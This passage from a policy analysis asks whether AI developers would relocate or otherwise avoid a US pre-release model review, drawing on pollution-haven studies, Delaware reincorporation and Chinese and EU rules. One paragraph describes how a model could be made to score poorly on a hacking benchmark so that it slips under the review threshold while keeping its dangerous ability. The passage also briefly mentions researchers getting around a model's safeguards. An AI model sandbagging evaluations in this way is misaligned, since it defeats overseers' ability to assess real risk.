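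The first year's trade figures can show little about whether the EU's carbon border charge works, because nobody has paid it yet. According to Expometals' *CBAM in 2026*, importers cannot buy certificates until February 2027 and must hand in the first ones by 30 September that year. ICAP, an association of governments that run carbon markets, reports that the EU is also cutting the free permits that the charge replaces by only 2.5% for 2026. The charge will reach its full level in 2034.

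Importers had a reason to stock up on foreign steel before January 2026, but S&P Global, which tracks shipping, found no strong evidence that they did. Imports of steel and fertiliser dropped in the first week of the year and appeared to recover in the second. *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade* reports some adjustment in that trade. Steel made up 98% of the 1.66 million tonnes that importers declared under the scheme in the first six days, according to The Brussels Times' *Tougher EU customs checks as carbon border rules enforce 50-tonne limits*.

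Bruegel points out that the design does nothing for European companies that sell abroad, where their rivals pay no European carbon price. Companies can also avoid the charge by importing finished goods that contain the steel. Eurometal's *CBAM transition period report published, scope expansion considered for post-2026* describes a European Commission proposal to close that gap from 2028 by covering products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium.

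A rule requiring review of every AI model sold in the United States would share both weaknesses. For example, a foreign product built on an unreviewed model could reach Americans unless the rule also covered such products.

### Porter's argument that strict rules help

In the 1990s Michael Porter, a business scholar at Harvard, argued that strict pollution rules can help companies compete, contrary to what economists assumed. Pollution is often wasted material or energy, and Porter thought companies overlook many chances to save it. In his view, a strict rule makes them look for these savings, which can exceed the cost of complying if the rule sets a goal and lets companies choose the method. Companies in a strict country also get practice that will help them when other countries adopt similar rules.

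Critics usually object that profit-seeking companies should find such savings without a law. Economists therefore test two versions of the argument separately. The weak version is that strict rules lead companies to innovate or become more efficient. The strong version is that the gains outweigh the costs, making the companies more competitive.

The European evidence supports part of the weak version. De Jonghe and colleagues found that high emitters cut their emissions per euro of revenue by 8.5% relative to their peers, partly by buying greener companies, but among manufacturers the gain had faded by 2021. *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones. The regulated companies cut emissions by 14% in the first phase of the carbon market and 16% in the second, with no detectable loss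 of jobs or output, according to Mirova's summary of the same name.

These results fall short of the strong version, because a company that cuts its emissions without shrinking has not gained on its rivals. The job losses Greenstone found are evidence against the strong version, as is the Bundesbank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (2026), which found that recent changes in EU carbon pricing measurably hurt the finances of regulated companies, though by a manageable amount. But Greenstone also cites research by Berman and Bui on the strict air rules around Los Angeles as evidence that regulation may do companies and their workers no harm, or even benefit them.

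Porter's mechanism would probably be weak under a fixed review window. Under a carbon price, a company saves money on every tonne of emissions it avoids, but a 30-day wait delays safe and dangerous models equally. Shorter reviews for developers that submit good safety evidence would reward safer development. Reviews might also help developers sell to cautious customers such as banks, but nobody has tested whether customers pay more for a reviewed model.

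### How AI development scores

The pollution studies suggest which features make an industry likely to leave. The next table scores AI developers on those features, assuming the review covers only models made in the United States, so a developer could escape it by moving. The scores are judgements, because no study has measured whether AI companies move to avoid reviews.

| Feature | Evidence from factories | AI development | Pressure to leave |
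|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule | About 1% of materials costs on average, too little to shift most trade | About 0.6% of a year's revenue per launch for a 9-day delay, nearly 5% for 69 days | Low for a 30-day window, moderate for a 90-day one |
| Fixed plant | Industries with expensive buildings stay | Data centres cost billions of dollars and need large power supplies | Low for existing sites, moderate for new ones |
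| Clustering | No clear effect | Researchers work in a few cities | Low |
| Transport cost | Goods that are cheap to ship probably move more | Sending a model's answers abroad costs almost nothing | High |
| Tradability | Trade alone is a poor guide to who will leave | Most customers can use a model that runs in another country | High |

The cost figures use the high estimate of what the hold on GPT-5.6 cost OpenAI, about $28 million a day. At that rate, the 9-day delay from a 30-day review in the earlier example would cost about $250 million, and the 69-day delay from a 90-day review would cost about $1.9 billion. A developer with two such launches a year would lose twice as much. Manufacturers' pollution costs came to about 1% of their spending on materials, and so to an even smaller share of their sales. As a share of sales, a 90-day review would be a heavier burden than pollution costs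 were for the average American factory.

The best argument that AI companies would leave is that their services are easy to sell across borders. A cement maker has to stay near its customers, while an AI developer in Canada could serve New York as well as one in California. Some governments and banks, though, insist on suppliers or data centres in their own country. The EU's test for industries that might move abroad would probably have classed the whole AI industry as at risk because of its trade alone, whatever a safety review cost. But that test also gave free permits to many manufacturers that did not change their plans because of them.

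Data centres make it harder for AI companies to leave, just as expensive plants kept heavy industry in place, because a company cannot take them along. But AI companies are growing so fast that much of the computing they will use in a few years has not been built yet. Greenstone found that strict rules slowed the growth of existing plants, and Hanna found that companies responded by expanding abroad. An AI company would probably respond to a safety review in the same way, keeping its American sites and building the next one abroad. Cheap power could draw it abroad even without a review, so it would be hard to tell afterwards how much of the expansion a review had caused.

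Developers can also rent computing in one country and employ their researchers in another, so training a model abroad is much easier than moving the company. Whether this would avoid a review depends on the rule, which could apply to where the model is trained, where the staff work or where the company has its headquarters. Researchers are easier to move than steel mills, but a company that moved them would lose those who refused to go, and nearby rivals would want to hire them.

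Export controls have no counterpart in the pollution studies. The United States restricts where companies can send the most advanced AI chips, so a developer building abroad might need the government's permission to equip the site, and officials could demand a review in return. The order that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that the government can also use export controls against a model. An American developer that trained its models overseas would still be subject to both kinds of control. A foreign developer with its own supply of chips would not, but it would have no need to leave the United States because it is already based elsewhere.

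Ederington and colleagues suggest that industries may ignore differences in rules that they expect to be temporary. American AI policy changes quickly. In the spring of 2026, the proposed window shrank from 90 days to 30 within two weeks. A large data centre takes far longer than that to build and runs for many years, so a company choosing a site would have to guess what the rules will be in both countries long after the current order has changed.

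## Whether companies change their legal home to escape rules

Moving a data centre abroad is expensive, but an American company can switch to another state's corporate law by getting approval from its board and shareholders and filing some papers. Corporate law governs relations between a company's managers and its shareholders, such as who must approve a merger, when shareholders can sue and which records they can see. A company may choose any state's corporate law regardless of where it does business, so it can switch without moving its operations.

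About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have chosen Delaware as their legal home, according to *Is “DExit” real?* (Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues, 2026). Delaware has more registered companies than people.

### Whether the states race to the bottom or the top

In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware had attracted company registrations at shareholders' expense. *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000) sets out his argument. Corporate fees and related services brought in about a quarter of the state's revenue, and 40% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange had registered there. Managers decide where a company registers, so a state that wants the fees has to please them. If another state offered managers more, Delaware would match it, and the states would race to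 the bottom. Cary wanted the federal government to set minimum protections for shareholders everywhere.

Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a federal judge, replied in 1977 that competition among states would produce better law. He argued that investors pay less for shares in a company whose legal home lets managers take advantage of shareholders. That company raises money on worse terms than its competitors, and its profits and share price fall. Eventually someone can buy it cheaply and move it to a state with better law. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to choose a state that investors like.

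Winter's argument works only because bad corporate law hurts investors, who also set the share price. AI safety rules mostly protect people outside the company. If criminals used an unreviewed model to shut down a hospital, the patients would have no similar influence over the developer. So even if Winter was right about corporate law, competition between countries to host AI developers would not by itself produce good safety rules.

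### What Delaware law is worth to investors

If Winter was right, investors should value Delaware companies more highly than similar companies elsewhere. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Daines, 2001) found that Delaware companies had a significantly higher Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, than companies of similar size, profitability and industry. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which fits Winter's account of how the market disciplines managers.

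Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, extended the method to later years and got a different result. Small Delaware companies were worth more from 1991 to 1996 but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. Subramanian's 2002 draft had put the premium for 1991–96 at 2–3% without separating small companies from large ones. The premium may have disappeared because Delaware's courts became friendlier to managers fighting takeovers in the mid-1990s, which left its law much like other states'.

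Even a lasting premium for Delaware companies would not prove that competition between states improves corporate law. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, pointed out that companies do not end up in Delaware at random. Those that move there may already be stronger, or may put the move to a vote when business is good. Delaware could also be the best state in a bad system, if competition had pushed every state to protect managers too much. *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) found that companies registered outside their home state, in Delaware or elsewhere, paid investors more for capital, though local favouritism may explain part of that.

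The choice of state seems to have made little difference to the value of most large companies. That is one reason to expect few of them to move, so their staying is only limited evidence of how companies would respond to rules that cost them more.

### Most companies do not shop around

In a separate 2003 study, Bebchuk and Cohen found that companies strongly preferred to register either in the state where they had their headquarters or in Delaware. Almost none compared all 50 states.

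Most states did not try very hard to attract companies either. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, calculated what each state would earn by attracting a typical public company that did no business there. Apart from Delaware, only Georgia would have collected more than $1,000 a year. Nevada, supposedly Delaware's leading competitor, had about 250 public companies, and Kahan and Kamar estimated that it earned a total of $26,200 a year from registering them. Such small sums give a state little reason to weaken its law. Kahan and Kamar also thought that other states would struggle to match Delaware's advantages, such as its specialised business court, the Court of Chancery. In the late 1990s, the court heard about 500 business cases a year, and parties appealed only 5% of its decisions.

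Researchers disagree about what companies look for when they choose a legal home. Bebchuk and colleagues report that states with more anti-takeover laws, which protect managers, were more successful at attracting registrations. Eldar and Magnolfi, in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, studied choices from 1995 to 2013 and concluded that most companies dislike such laws, and that small companies account for Nevada's growth. Their model allows for the many companies that stay where they are without reconsidering. A study that ignores this inertia can mistake it for approval of the state's law, so theirs is probably the better guide to what companies want.

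### Europeans who registered in Britain

Europe offers a cleaner test of how much small costs matter, because a court gave companies there a choice of legal home that they had not had before. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled on Centros, a company that a Danish couple had registered in Britain. Denmark required new companies to put up substantial capital, and Britain did not. The court held that Denmark had to let Centros open a Danish branch, even though the company did no business in Britain. Bebchuk and colleagues called the ruling "potentially sweeping".

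In 2008 the economists Becht, Mayer and Wagner studied the companies that people from other European countries registered in Britain after this and later rulings. Registrations rose sharply, and the cost and time of setting up a company at home partly explained why more came from some countries than others. Entrepreneurs who faced a long wait or a large capital requirement at home had the most to gain from registering cheaply in Britain.

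The companies that registered in Britain were mostly new and small. Their founders had to register somewhere, so choosing Britain saved them money and disrupted nothing. Moving would disrupt an established company more, because its contracts, advisers and investors are used to its current law. In AI, too, a start-up choosing its first base would probably respond to a rule more readily than an established developer would. But registering in Britain changed only the corporate law that applied to a company, so a builder in Copenhagen with a British company still had to follow Danish building rules.

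### The Tesla ruling and the companies that left

On 30 January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled the $56 billion pay package that Tesla had awarded Elon Musk in 2018, although shareholders had approved it. Musk held 21.9% of the company. The judge ruled that, in the circumstances, this gave him control over the pay negotiations, so the court had to examine whether the deal was fair. Musk told other companies never to register in Delaware, and Tesla moved its legal home to Texas that June.

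In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court made it easier for companies to leave the state. The case concerned a plan by Tripadvisor's controlling shareholder to move the travel company to Nevada, where the law protects directors more. The court ruled that judges should normally defer to a board that decides to move, unless the people in charge stand to gain something concrete, such as escape from a pending lawsuit. Tripadvisor also expected to save money. According to the analysis *DExit*, it was paying Delaware about $250,725 a year, compared with a $500 licence fee in Nevada.

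*DExit Trends*, by the economic consulting firm Analysis Group, covers public companies worth at least $250 million. From January 2024 to 1 July 2026, 33 of them moved their legal home out of Delaware and five moved theirs in. The next table shows the nine largest departures, with each company's value when it moved.

| Company | Moved | New home | Value ($ billion) | Votes held by the largest shareholder |
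|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2024 | Texas | 582 | 22% |
| Trade Desk | November 2024 | Nevada | 58 | 49% |
| Simon Property Group | May 2025 | Indiana | 53 | 14% |
| Roblox | May 2025 | Nevada | 59 | 61% |
| Affirm | July 2025 | Nevada | 22 | 45% |
| Coinbase | December 2025 | Texas | 68 | 49% |
| Datadog | April 2026 | Nevada | 46 | 17% |
| Samsara | May 2026 | Nevada | 18 | 40% |
| Dell | June 2026 | Texas | 258 | 78% |

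Together these nine companies were worth about $1.16 trillion, half of it from Tesla. The departures look much smaller when counted by number of companies. The United States had 3,579 listed companies of at least this size in June 2026, across all states. If two-thirds of them were registered in Delaware, as in the Fortune 500, about 1.4% of Delaware's large companies left in two and a half years.

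In six of the nine companies, one person or group held more than a third of the votes. The adviser ISS, in *The U.S. Reincorporation Race*, saw the same pattern among the prominent companies that had left or threatened to leave by mid-2025, and linked it to court rulings unfavorable to controlled companies. Winter's mechanism is weak in such companies. Michael Dell holds 78% of the votes at Dell, so nobody can mount a hostile takeover, and he can use the same votes to pass a proposal to move.

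Changing a company's legal home takes only paperwork, but the shareholders it would hurt get a vote and sometimes block it. In June 2026 a proposal to move the aircraft maker Archer Aviation from Delaware to Texas got only 31% of the vote. Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* reported partway through that year's shareholder meetings that 17 companies had proposed the same move and investors had approved 11.

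### How Delaware responded

Delaware changed its corporate law before it was clear how many companies would leave. On 25 March 2025, less than 14 months after the Tesla ruling, its House passed Senate Bill 21 by 32 votes to 7, and Governor Matt Meyer signed it within hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delaware Corporate Overhaul Signed Into Law by Governor* (2025). The lawyers Schwartz, Frawley and Weinberg wrote in *Delaware Enacts Important Corporate Law Reforms* (2025) that both houses had acted swiftly "to stem the tide" of announced departures.

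Delaware's SB21 protects deals between a company and its controlling shareholder from most court challenges if either a committee with at least two independent directors or a majority of the independent shareholders approves them (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*). Deals that take a company off the stock market need both approvals. The law also narrows the records that shareholders can demand. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes doesn't count as controlling unless they can choose most of the board. Musk, with 21.9% of Tesla, would have fallen below that threshold.

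Delaware had lost little revenue directly to departing companies when it passed SB21. The governor's announcement, *Governor Meyer Signs SB21 Strengthening Delaware Corporate Law* (Delaware News, 2025), valued the state's incorporation business at roughly $2.2 billion a year, more than a third of the state budget. If all 33 companies that had left by July 2026 had each been paying as much as Tripadvisor, their departure cost Delaware about $8 million a year, or 0.4% of that sum, and most of them left after the law passed. Legislators acted because they feared many more companies would follow Tesla, and the private equity industry was lobbying for the same changes. *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* argued that history made a mass exodus less likely than the bill's supporters claimed.

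This is close to a pure case of regulatory chill. The reaction may still have been rational, because a legislature that gets a third of its budget from one source has good reason to fear even a small chance of losing it.

Delaware's bill may have cost investors money. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, compared Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies registered elsewhere. When legislators announced the bill, the Delaware companies' shares fell by about 1.4% relative to the others. The losses were concentrated in companies with large shareholders and in those with two classes of shares, which usually give insiders extra votes. Insiders at those companies had the most to gain from the bill, so the pattern supports Cary. But *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) found that the two groups' values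 moved similarly after the bill's introduction. A difference of 1.4% is small beside ordinary swings in share prices, so the choice of comparison companies and dates can decide the result. Khoo and Tallarita's finding is still more persuasive than the average alone would be, because the losses were concentrated where theory would predict them.

Within weeks, Delaware's competitors Nevada and Texas changed their laws again. In May 2025 Nevada passed a law that shields directors unless they commit fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Texas made it harder for shareholders to sue and to see directors' emails. Kahan and Kamar wrote in 2002 that serious competition between the states could still develop, and by 2025 it had.

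### Court rulings and the 2026 figures

On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package. It held that cancelling the award had been the wrong remedy and did not decide whether the award was fair, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). Tesla had been a Texas company for 18 months by then. On 27 February 2026 the same court upheld Senate Bill 21, including its application to deals made before it passed.

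Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State's Business Law* (2026) quotes the governor's spokesperson as saying afterwards that the law had "made sure companies stayed". The figures for large companies do not support that well. Twelve left Delaware in the first half of 2026, against 21 in the previous two years, so the rate more than doubled after the law passed. More might have left without it, and new laws in Texas and Nevada were drawing companies away.

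New companies kept choosing Delaware. *More on "DExit"* (2026) cites a dataset by the law professor Andrew Verstein in which Delaware registrations rose sharply in 2025, both in number and relative to other states. Among companies worth at least $250 million that went public, Delaware's share fell to 77% in 2025 and then rose to 87% in the first half of 2026. Measured by company value, its share in that half-year was only 7%, because SpaceX listed as a Texas company worth $1.77 trillion. SpaceX is not in the count of 33 because it left Delaware while still private, although it was worth more than the nine largest departures combined.

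A company that moves to another state for its laws also risks those laws changing. In November 2026 Texas elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, and a Bloomberg column in Newsday, *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), predicted that the state's shift towards favoring company insiders would weaken.

### What re-registering would do for an AI developer

A developer could not escape a pre-release review by reincorporating in another state. The review in Executive Order 14409 concerns a model's ability in cyber operations, which does not depend on where its developer is incorporated. The order is also federal, so it applies in every state. Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas changed which state's law governs its shareholders' lawsuits, but its cars still have to meet federal safety standards.

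Loewenstein disagreed with a New Jersey committee's claim that a state would drive companies away if it protected the public through its corporate law. Loewenstein argued that companies choose where to operate based on workers, taxes and markets, and that states protect the public mainly through other laws, such as those on pollution and safety. A company cannot escape those laws by filing papers to change its legal home.

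Registering abroad would do little more to help a developer escape rules. Two of the 18 companies that proposed leaving Delaware in the first half of 2025 were going to the Cayman Islands. A developer with a Cayman parent company and researchers in San Francisco would still depend on American government contracts and data centres, and officials could still use export controls against its models. It might be worse off, since the order that shut down Claude Fable 5 treated foreigners as the risk. Registration would matter only if lawmakers wrote a rule that applied just to American-registered companies, which a developer could easily avoid by registering elsewhere.

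Corporate law could indirectly affect whether developers take part in a voluntary review. Suppose a developer skips the review and releases a model that causes an expensive disaster. Shareholders might bring a derivative action, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, against the directors who made that decision. Texas now lets companies set a minimum stake for the shareholders who sue, up to 3% of the shares. In a company worth as much as Dell was in June 2026, 3% would be $7.7 billion. A developer that moved to Texas and adopted the limit could still take part in the review, but its directors would face less risk of a lawsuit if they declined.

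Registration data are still useful for judging how many developers might physically leave. Only about one in 70 of Delaware's large companies left in two and a half years, even though moving cost them almost nothing. A developer would also have to move people and machines. This comparison favours supporters of review, but corporate law made little difference to most companies' value, so most had little reason to leave. A developer facing a 90-day review could have much more reason. The controlling shareholders whom the Delaware rulings did affect were much more willing to leave.

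There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one would matter far more to Washington than losing any single company mattered to Delaware. Delaware lost about $250,000 a year in fees when Tripadvisor left. If a leading AI company left the United States, the country would lose jobs, tax revenue and part of its technical lead. Officials could therefore give in to a threat that was very unlikely to be carried out. In the spring of 2026, the White House cut its proposed window from 90 days to 30 before any developer had left.

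## Which developers a review covers and which escape it

A developer can gain from a review without relocating if the review delays its competitors but does not cover it. Under the head-start rule, only the difference between the companies' waits counts, so a review's effect on competition depends on which developers it covers.

### The American framework

Executive Order 14409 left the details of the review to officials, who finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials discussed it behind closed doors with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Chinese business news service Yicai reported that only the companies that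 attended learned the terms (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers and who has access to it.

The best account of the White House framework's terms comes from people who described them to the Wall Street Journal (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). They said the framework covers a model only if an American company made it, the company keeps its parameters private, and benchmarks show state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking. The company would voluntarily submit a covered model for testing before release, while American open-weight models are exempt. The threshold is classified, and the Journal's sources expected companies and the White House to disagree about what counts as state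 of the art.

The same people thought the framework would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models, might escape it because their models are weaker.

Epoch AI's scores give some idea of how much the exempt companies could gain. Of the 15 launches between November 2025 and August 2026 that trailed the record, ten came from companies that the framework does not or might not reach: six from Chinese developers, two from Meta and two from xAI. But only four of the 15 were within 100 days of the frontier, and three of those were from Anthropic or Google, so most of the closest rivals would also have to wait for review.

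Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and xAI's Grok 4.6 arrived about six months behind OpenAI. A nine-day delay uses up 5% of a 181-day lead, and a 69-day delay uses up 38%. An exempt company would also lose its exemption as it caught up, because coverage depends on how capable its models are.

A threshold based on hacking ability gives developers a reason to score just below it. Removing that ability from the public version of a model makes the public safer and lets the developer avoid the wait for review. But the developer also avoids the wait if the model merely performs badly on the test, and then the danger remains. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to game, but also makes it harder for honest developers to plan.

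### Reviews since August

Claude Opus 5 came out in July, before the framework was ready. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September, and in November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Reviews may have delayed some launches by days or weeks, but the leading companies kept releasing flagship models after the framework took effect, and OpenAI released two within about three months. The launch dates don't show how long the government had each model, or whether the model counted as covered. A November launch could have followed a 30-day review that overlapped entirely with the company's own tests, or a week of testing by CAISI.

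Companies have little real freedom to refuse a review. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up after a launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the recall of Fable 5 in June is an implicit threat against every later model. As evidence it cites an Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for GPT-5.6. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, quotes a White House official who insisted that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI could legally have launched on 26 June but chose to wait until 9 July, which is consistent with both descriptions.

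Large developers all face the same threat if they decline review, so they are likely to wait for similar periods. If they could decline freely, one that declined would gain on the others.

A voluntary agreement extended some duties to companies that the framework might miss. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Such auditors examine how a company manages risk, and they can work while it develops and sells its models. The accord therefore adds costs for Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, but it need not delay any launch.

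Conner also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute reportedly lost access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models in September. Kelly noted that Anthropic had declined for the second time within a month to submit a model. If the framework did restrict sharing, it would shorten some launches, but only by removing a tester that had often found problems.

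### What Chinese developers must do before launch

Since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect, China has required companies to clear a review before launching a chatbot to the public. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a company that helps foreign businesses enter the Chinese market, outlines the steps for a developer with its own model.

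1. It asks the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, what it must file.
2. It files its algorithm separately, a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing".
3. It documents the model and the sources of its training data, and tests the model against a national standard that covers illegal content, discrimination, privacy, attacks through prompts, and whether the model refuses too much or too little.
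4. It gives officials test accounts on a working version.
5. It answers their questions, fixes what they find and receives a filing number, which it must display in the product.

An app that uses a model another developer has already filed needs only a lighter registration. Companies that change a model's parameters, or run their own copy of an open-weight model for the public, generally need the full filing.

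The CAC guarantees no processing time. Sabio estimates that a full filing takes up to several months, and longer waits are likely when officials find that the product lacks a control described in the paperwork. Sabio's employer sells help with filing, so it has some reason to stress the difficulty. Baidu first showed its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the rules took effect, so the public waited five and a half months. SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu opened theirs the same day, and China blocks ChatGPT, so Baidu lost no customers to rivals because of the wait.

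China has been clearing slightly more generative AI services each month. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 completed filings in 2025 and 748 in total by the end of that year. The total reached 988 by 30 June 2026, so officials cleared about 40 services a month in the first half of 2026, compared with 37 a month in 2025. There is no sign that the queue is getting worse, although these figures do not show how long each applicant waited.

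These rules do little to weaken the argument that a review hands the lead to China, because they cover only services that the public in mainland China can use, and American companies hardly compete there. A Chinese company appears to need no filing to sell access to its model in Texas or to publish the parameters for anyone to download. In the head-start rule, the Chinese rival's effective delay abroad is therefore close to zero. The American review does affect the markets where companies from both countries compete, because a hold like the one on GPT-5.6 delays the launch everywhere.

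The two countries also review models for different things. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the New York Times that the Chinese rules focus more on information control and data protection than on catastrophic risks (reprinted in The Star as *Move fast, but obey the rules*, 2026). *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that the Chinese government did not seem to monitor new models for cyber or biological abilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in summer 2026, seemingly without close scrutiny.

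### How China tightened its rules in 2026

In the second half of 2026, Beijing moved to extend its control to models that leave the country. In early July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that officials raised the idea of treating the theft or leakage of AI technology as a national security offence.

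On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. The controls would apply when a company licenses a model abroad or installs it on foreign servers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would not cover foreigners who use a model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October.

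Automatic licences would probably add little delay, and the most common way of selling a model abroad would need no licence. So the draft hardly changes the comparison for an American developer that has to wait 30 days. A proposal from Chen Bing of Nankai University would change it more. Cheung and Wang describe it as having three tiers. Ordinary models would need only a filing, frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment before release, and the most sensitive models would stay in China or open only in a limited way. If that assessment took 30 days, Chinese and American developers would face the same review, and neither would gain on the other.

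In July, three ChinaTalk writers put the chance that Beijing would stage the release of its first Mythos-class model or lock the model down at 55%, 65% and 80%. These are informed guesses, and the later offer of automatic licences points the other way. Yet Chinese companies have begun to hold back some abilities themselves. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column from December, reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, that Z.ai ran security reviews before releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 in stages, and that Tencent published an 81-page safety report with results from outside testers. Such work was rare until recently. In an analysis Thorbecke cites, only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.

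Chinese officials also plan legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. The fear that China will race ahead without checks is therefore out of date, but because of what it checks and where, its developers are still freer than American ones in foreign markets.

### What happens when the rule follows the sale

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells a model in the European Union, wherever they built it. Makers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computing used in training, must also notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and orders to withdraw a model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before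 they launch, so the Act sets no waiting period comparable to the American 30 days. It can still delay a launch because tests and documents take time, though the largest developers would spend much of that time anyway.

A French developer and an American one have the same duties when they sell in Paris, so neither should gain an advantage over the other there. American companies have still launched several AI products later in Europe than elsewhere.

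| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 114 days |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI, Meta's assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |

Ireland's data protection regulator had questions about how Bard handled personal data, and it objected to Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed its delay on the EU's competition rules for large platforms. None of these gaps came from a safety review, but they show what happens to a market when a leading product arrives months late.

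European developers gained little while American chatbots were missing from the EU. When Bard was unavailable, Europeans could use ChatGPT, so the company that benefited was probably also American. Mistral, the leading European developer, was founded in April 2023 and opened its chatbot to the public only in February 2024. It then had a few months without Claude's chatbot in the EU and more than a year without Meta AI, yet none of the leading launches of 2025 and 2026 on Epoch AI's index came from a European company. A local developer can benefit from a foreign rival's absence only if it has a product of similar quality ready.

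In China, local companies did have an advantage. Apple Intelligence completed its Chinese filing in July 2026, according to Sabio, 21 months after its American launch. The Chinese phone makers vivo and OPPO were on the regulator's first consolidated list of filed services, from 2024, so they could sell phones with approved AI features for two years while Apple could not. Apple's wait may have had other causes, such as trade politics, but Chinese rules do favour local products. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* describes approval as essentially tied to localised data, algorithms and models, and an app that uses an unfiled foreign model cannot normally use the lighter registration process. A rule that applies to every seller in a country can still displace foreign companies if it is much harder for them to satisfy.

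The next table compares the waits. The last three columns give the wait before a public launch in each market.

| Developer | United States | Mainland China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for models above the cyber threshold | Up to 30 days of government access, then trusted partners | Filing, with no fixed time | Tests and reports, no approval |
| Meta and SpaceX, if below the threshold | None | Filing, with no fixed time | Tests and reports, no approval |
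| American open-weight developers | None | Filing for a public service | Tests and reports if the model is powerful enough |
| Chinese developers | None | Filing, up to several months | Tests and reports, no approval |

Only American companies with the strongest closed models wait before launching in the United States. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) made this argument in June, warning that limits on release threatened to hand Chinese rivals a victory in developing and selling competing models abroad. The table supports Stratfor on who waits. Whether the wait gives Chinese rivals that victory depends on how many days it adds and how close they are to the American companies.

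### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that sells access to a closed model can change it after launch. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 when Amazon's researchers found a way around its safeguards, and it shut the model off within hours when the government demanded it. A developer that has published its model's parameters can do neither, because other people already have copies. For an open-weight model, the time before release is therefore the only chance to catch a fault. That makes a review more valuable than it is for a closed model, but the American framework exempts open-weight models.

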